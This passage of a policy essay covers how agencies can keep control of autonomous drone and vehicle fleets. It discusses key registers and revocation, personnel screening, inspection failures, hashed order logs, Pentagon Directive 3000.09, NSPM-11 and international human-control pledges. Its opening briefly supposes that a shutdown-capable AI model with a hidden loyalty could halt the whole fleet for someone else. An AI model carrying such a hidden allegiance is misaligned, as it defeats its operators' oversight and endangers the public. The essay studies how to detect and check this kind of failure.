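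The arrangement also needs two suppliers of similar quality. According to the post, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, leaving no comparable supplier to check its work. The model that can shut vehicles down is also a danger. If it had a hidden loyalty, whoever it served could stop all 1,024 vehicles in the invented fleet, though they could not direct them.

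## Who checks the chain of command?

If the agency's director loses her post, someone has to remove her key, and someone else should confirm that the vehicles no longer accept it. Both jobs require accurate records of who holds which post, and staff who are willing to report a colleague or superior who breaks the rules.

### Appointing and removing key holders

The agency needs a register that links each key to a person, and each person to the document that appointed them. The staff who keep the register should not hold order keys themselves. An auditor can then compare the register with the payroll and with the keys the vehicles accept. If the vehicles accept a key that is not in the register, it may belong to an intruder. The agency should already have revoked any key whose holder has left the payroll.

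In early 2000, Vitek Boden sent false commands to the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, which controlled 142 pumping stations by radio. He had worked for the company that installed the radio equipment, and the council had since turned him down for a job. He interfered dozens of times, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks and rivers. The system did not link access to employment, so he could still send commands after he left the company.

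### Screening the people

Under the Personnel Reliability Program, an officer interviews people and reviews their background and medical records before they work with American nuclear weapons. The checks continue afterwards, and members must report signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking, in themselves and in one another. In the mid-1970s the armed forces removed about 5,000 people a year from a programme of roughly 120,000 (about 4 per cent). At that rate, an agency with 25 key holders would remove about one a year for unreliability alone, so it would need a routine for removing people.

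The removals show that commanders used the programme, but not how many unreliable people they missed. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of launch officers at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, had cheated on monthly proficiency tests or had known about the cheating. These officers had passed the screening. Investigators found the cheating by chance during a drug inquiry. Commanders had treated perfect scores as a condition of promotion, which gave the officers a shared reason to keep quiet. A small group of key holders who answer to one boss could easily share a reason to keep quiet too.

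### Inspections and how they fail

In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber instead of unarmed ones. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing from storage. Several teams should have checked the missiles along the way. A series of checks gives little protection if each team assumes that the previous team did its check properly.

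Outside inspectors can catch bad habits, unless the people they inspect know the test in advance. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that stores highly enriched uranium. When inspectors returned to assess the guards, an inspector found a copy of an upcoming test in a patrol vehicle.

Inspectors also miss things they are not shown. Until the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked material that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. An inspector who examines only the keys on a fleet's register could make the same mistake, and should also read directly from the vehicles which keys they accept.

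### A record of orders that outsiders can hold

The agency could prove later what it ordered without revealing its orders now. Each night it hashes every entry in the day's log, then hashes the results in pairs until one 32-byte value is left. It sends that value to a court or a parliamentary auditor. At ten orders per vehicle per day, the invented fleet's log has 10,240 entries, and the pairing takes 14 rounds. If a judge asks about one order months later, the agency hands over that entry with 14 hashes, which total 448 bytes. The judge recomputes the nightly value and compares it with the one sent that night to see whether the entry has changed. Each entry should include a random number so that outsiders can't guess its contents and check the guess against its hash.

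This method can't reveal an order that nobody logged. To find one, an inspector has to compare the log with the orders stored in the vehicles. If 1 per cent of a day's orders were missing from the log, a random sample of 300 stored orders would have about a 95 per cent chance of including one. If only one order were missing, the chance would be about 3 per cent. An inspector might be looking for a single illegal order, so a computer should compare all 10,240 orders.

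### Practising the loss of control

To test whether revocation works, the agency could remove one control station's key on an ordinary day, then send a harmless order signed with that key and count the vehicles that carry it out. If authority lasts 30 minutes, none should do so more than 30 minutes after the key is removed. If 100 randomly chosen vehicles all reject the order, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 30 of the 1,024 would have carried it out. Testing the whole fleet would remove that uncertainty, but a mistake could then strand every vehicle, as happened to many robotaxis in Wuhan.

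One precedent is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly switches off the company's own servers. Netflix runs it during working hours, when engineers are there to fix whatever breaks.

The exercise should test the staff too. An examiner could give the duty officer a letter announcing the director's dismissal and time how long the officer takes to revoke the director's key. The letter should sometimes be a forgery, because an attacker who can trick the staff into revoking keys can lock out the legitimate director without stealing one.

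### Reporting what went wrong

When the Polish heat plant reported its stoppage, investigators found an attack that the staff had not recognised. But a company that expects to be punished may leave the worst part of an incident out of its report. In October 2023 a robotaxi from the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car had thrown her into its path. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety regulator did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine.

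American aviation tries to remove the fear of punishment for reporting one's own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. Their regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they are reported within ten days. This works for honest mistakes, but it gives someone who has deliberately misused a key no reason to come forward.

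### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, contains the main American rules on autonomous weapons. It requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

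Reviewers have to verify that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that an autonomous weapon operates only within the intended time and area. They also check that trained operators have clear procedures for switching off its functions. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

Many systems don't have to go through this review. It isn't required for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, or for some defensive weapons under human supervision. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed drones. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

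All the reviewers work for the Pentagon. The directive has no rule on who holds order keys or how long to keep records of orders, though other Pentagon rules cover cybersecurity and key material. Its closest provision requires technology that "relevant personnel" can audit.

Officials disagree about what the directive means by human judgement. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, writes that the requirement for human judgement does not mean an operator must be in the loop. The directive's text supports the Congressional Research Service, since it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

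#### From "loss of control" to "interfering"

The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

The 2023 definition of failure covers more kinds of attack than the older wording, and its list includes jamming, spoofing and infiltration of the supply chain. But the older wording named the worst outcome, which is someone else taking control of the weapon. The 2023 definition measures success by whether unintended attacks are reduced to "acceptable levels", so an enemy capturing a drone and using only its camera would hardly count against that measure.

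The 2023 version also lacks the 2012 rule on semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact. The omission may matter little, because a weapon designed to select new targets by itself would no longer fit the definition of semi-autonomous. Neither version deals with an authorised person who gives an unlawful order.

#### The update that was due in September

In NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update was meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also called for a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and, within 120 days, standard testing methods. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI but orders no inspection by anyone outside the government. Nguyen and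 Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command instead of with external regulators.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July the update was still pending, and Tan (2026) was still arguing over what its definitions should be in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so its contents are unknown. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without making it public. Members of Congress should know which, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

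The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) had asked how the Pentagon would prevent foreign actors from manipulating these weapons to cause friendly fire or harm civilians. A published update could have at least outlined an answer.

Congress could make the reviews harder to change. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

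#### Too few people to do the checking

The directive relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to judge whether weapons have met realistic standards. A reorganisation in May 2025 cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). That leaves nearly six programmes for each civilian post, up from about two, though military staff do some of the work. Warren has criticised the cuts, but her figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests.

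Another GAO report, from October 2026, examined the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks set in 2022 were unfinished, and the division supporting the work had filled three of its ten posts (Bureaucracy Times, *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*, 2026). Pentagon officials acknowledge that AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

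GAO also found that the Pentagon had no measure of whether it was putting its responsible AI policies into practice. The number of the 64 tasks it has finished is therefore not evidence that any particular weapon is safe or unsafe.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for drones and other robotic forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities". U.S. military services, such as the Army, mostly train and equip forces, while combatant commands direct them in operations. The new command would apparently do some of both, as the command for special forces already does. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will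 also set up a component command.

A memo of 30 November set the first deadlines. The team setting up the command has to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent's report on the memo. Some powers could then move to the command through internal orders, with little public debate.

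There is no public information on whether the new commander will hold the order keys, approve software or be able to recall another commander's drones. The memo is one page of dates, so the omission is unsurprising. The answers may be classified or still undecided.

Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and adapt equipment quickly in the field. Units that change their drones' algorithms every few weeks could repeatedly trigger the directive's requirement for a new review, or be tempted to call every change minor. A commander who both chooses the software and gives the orders would hold two of the most powerful means of controlling the fleet. But the Pentagon's drone programmes are scattered, and a single headquarters could at least keep a complete register of who can command which systems. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Hegseth had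 already begun to centralise buying with a memo that put one manager in charge of unmanned systems.

### Human control in other countries

Other governments use similar phrases. Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", NATO's principles for "clear human responsibility", and 42 states asked for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares these phrases and notes that Australia did not join the 42. The British rules, published in November 2024, also require defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. An auditor can question that officer, but the officer is still part of the organisation.

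NATO's phrase is the most useful of these for determining who commands a drone, because someone with stolen keys is human but has no recognised responsibility for it.

In November 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

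Neither government published a way to check the other's conduct, and checking would be difficult even with goodwill on both sides. Inspectors can count missiles, but the only difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may be a single setting, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. The statements could still make an exposed violation more embarrassing, and officers on both sides can cite them when they refuse to remove a human from a decision.

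### Drones that broadcast their identity

Outsiders can check a little more about civilian drones. American and European rules require most of them to broadcast an identification number, their position and the location of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the broadcasts. US regulators began enforcing their rule in March 2024.

Most of the broadcasts are not authenticated. The technical standard behind the American rule makes an authentication message optional for manufacturers. Someone with a cheap transmitter can therefore announce drones that do not exist, or use another drone's number. In June 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force published *RFC 9575*, which lets drones sign their broadcasts and receivers check the signatures against keys in a registry.

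Even a signed broadcast could give a spoofed position, and a hijacked drone would still broadcast its owner's number. But the broadcasts could help the public check an agency's claims. If an agency said that 40 of its 1,024 vehicles had flown over a protest, residents with a few receivers could count them. This would not work for most military fleets, which don't have to broadcast. They have good reason not to, since soldiers in Ukraine have feared that a similar signal from DJI drones would lead the enemy to the pilot.

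### How much should outsiders see?

Directive 3000.09 is public, but it doesn't show which weapons have passed a review. The Pentagon would not comment on any particular weapon when a reporter asked, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress gets more information, because until the end of 2029 the defence secretary must send its defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

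Supporters of openness can cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An agency that follows this rule can publish how many people must approve an order and who may appoint them. Outsiders sometimes notice problems that insiders miss, as when the State Department found the intrusion Microsoft had overlooked. Soldiers and officials who might have to resist a coup also need to know in advance what a lawful order looks like.

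Some details do help an attacker. A spy who knows the names of key holders knows whom to bribe or threaten. If an enemy knows that authority lasts 30 minutes, it knows how long it has to jam the fleet, though it could probably learn this by watching. Inspection reports are the hardest case, because they describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. In 2017 the Pentagon stopped publishing even the overall results of its nuclear inspections, saying that adversaries could learn from them. This also spares commanders some embarrassment, because the public can no longer find out when their units fail.

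There are strong reasons to keep names, locations and unrepaired faults secret, but only weak reasons to hide the rules for appointing and removing people. A government can also let cleared auditors see the secret material and publish their conclusions. GAO did this with the testing office, reporting how many people were left to check the weapons without revealing the weapons' faults.
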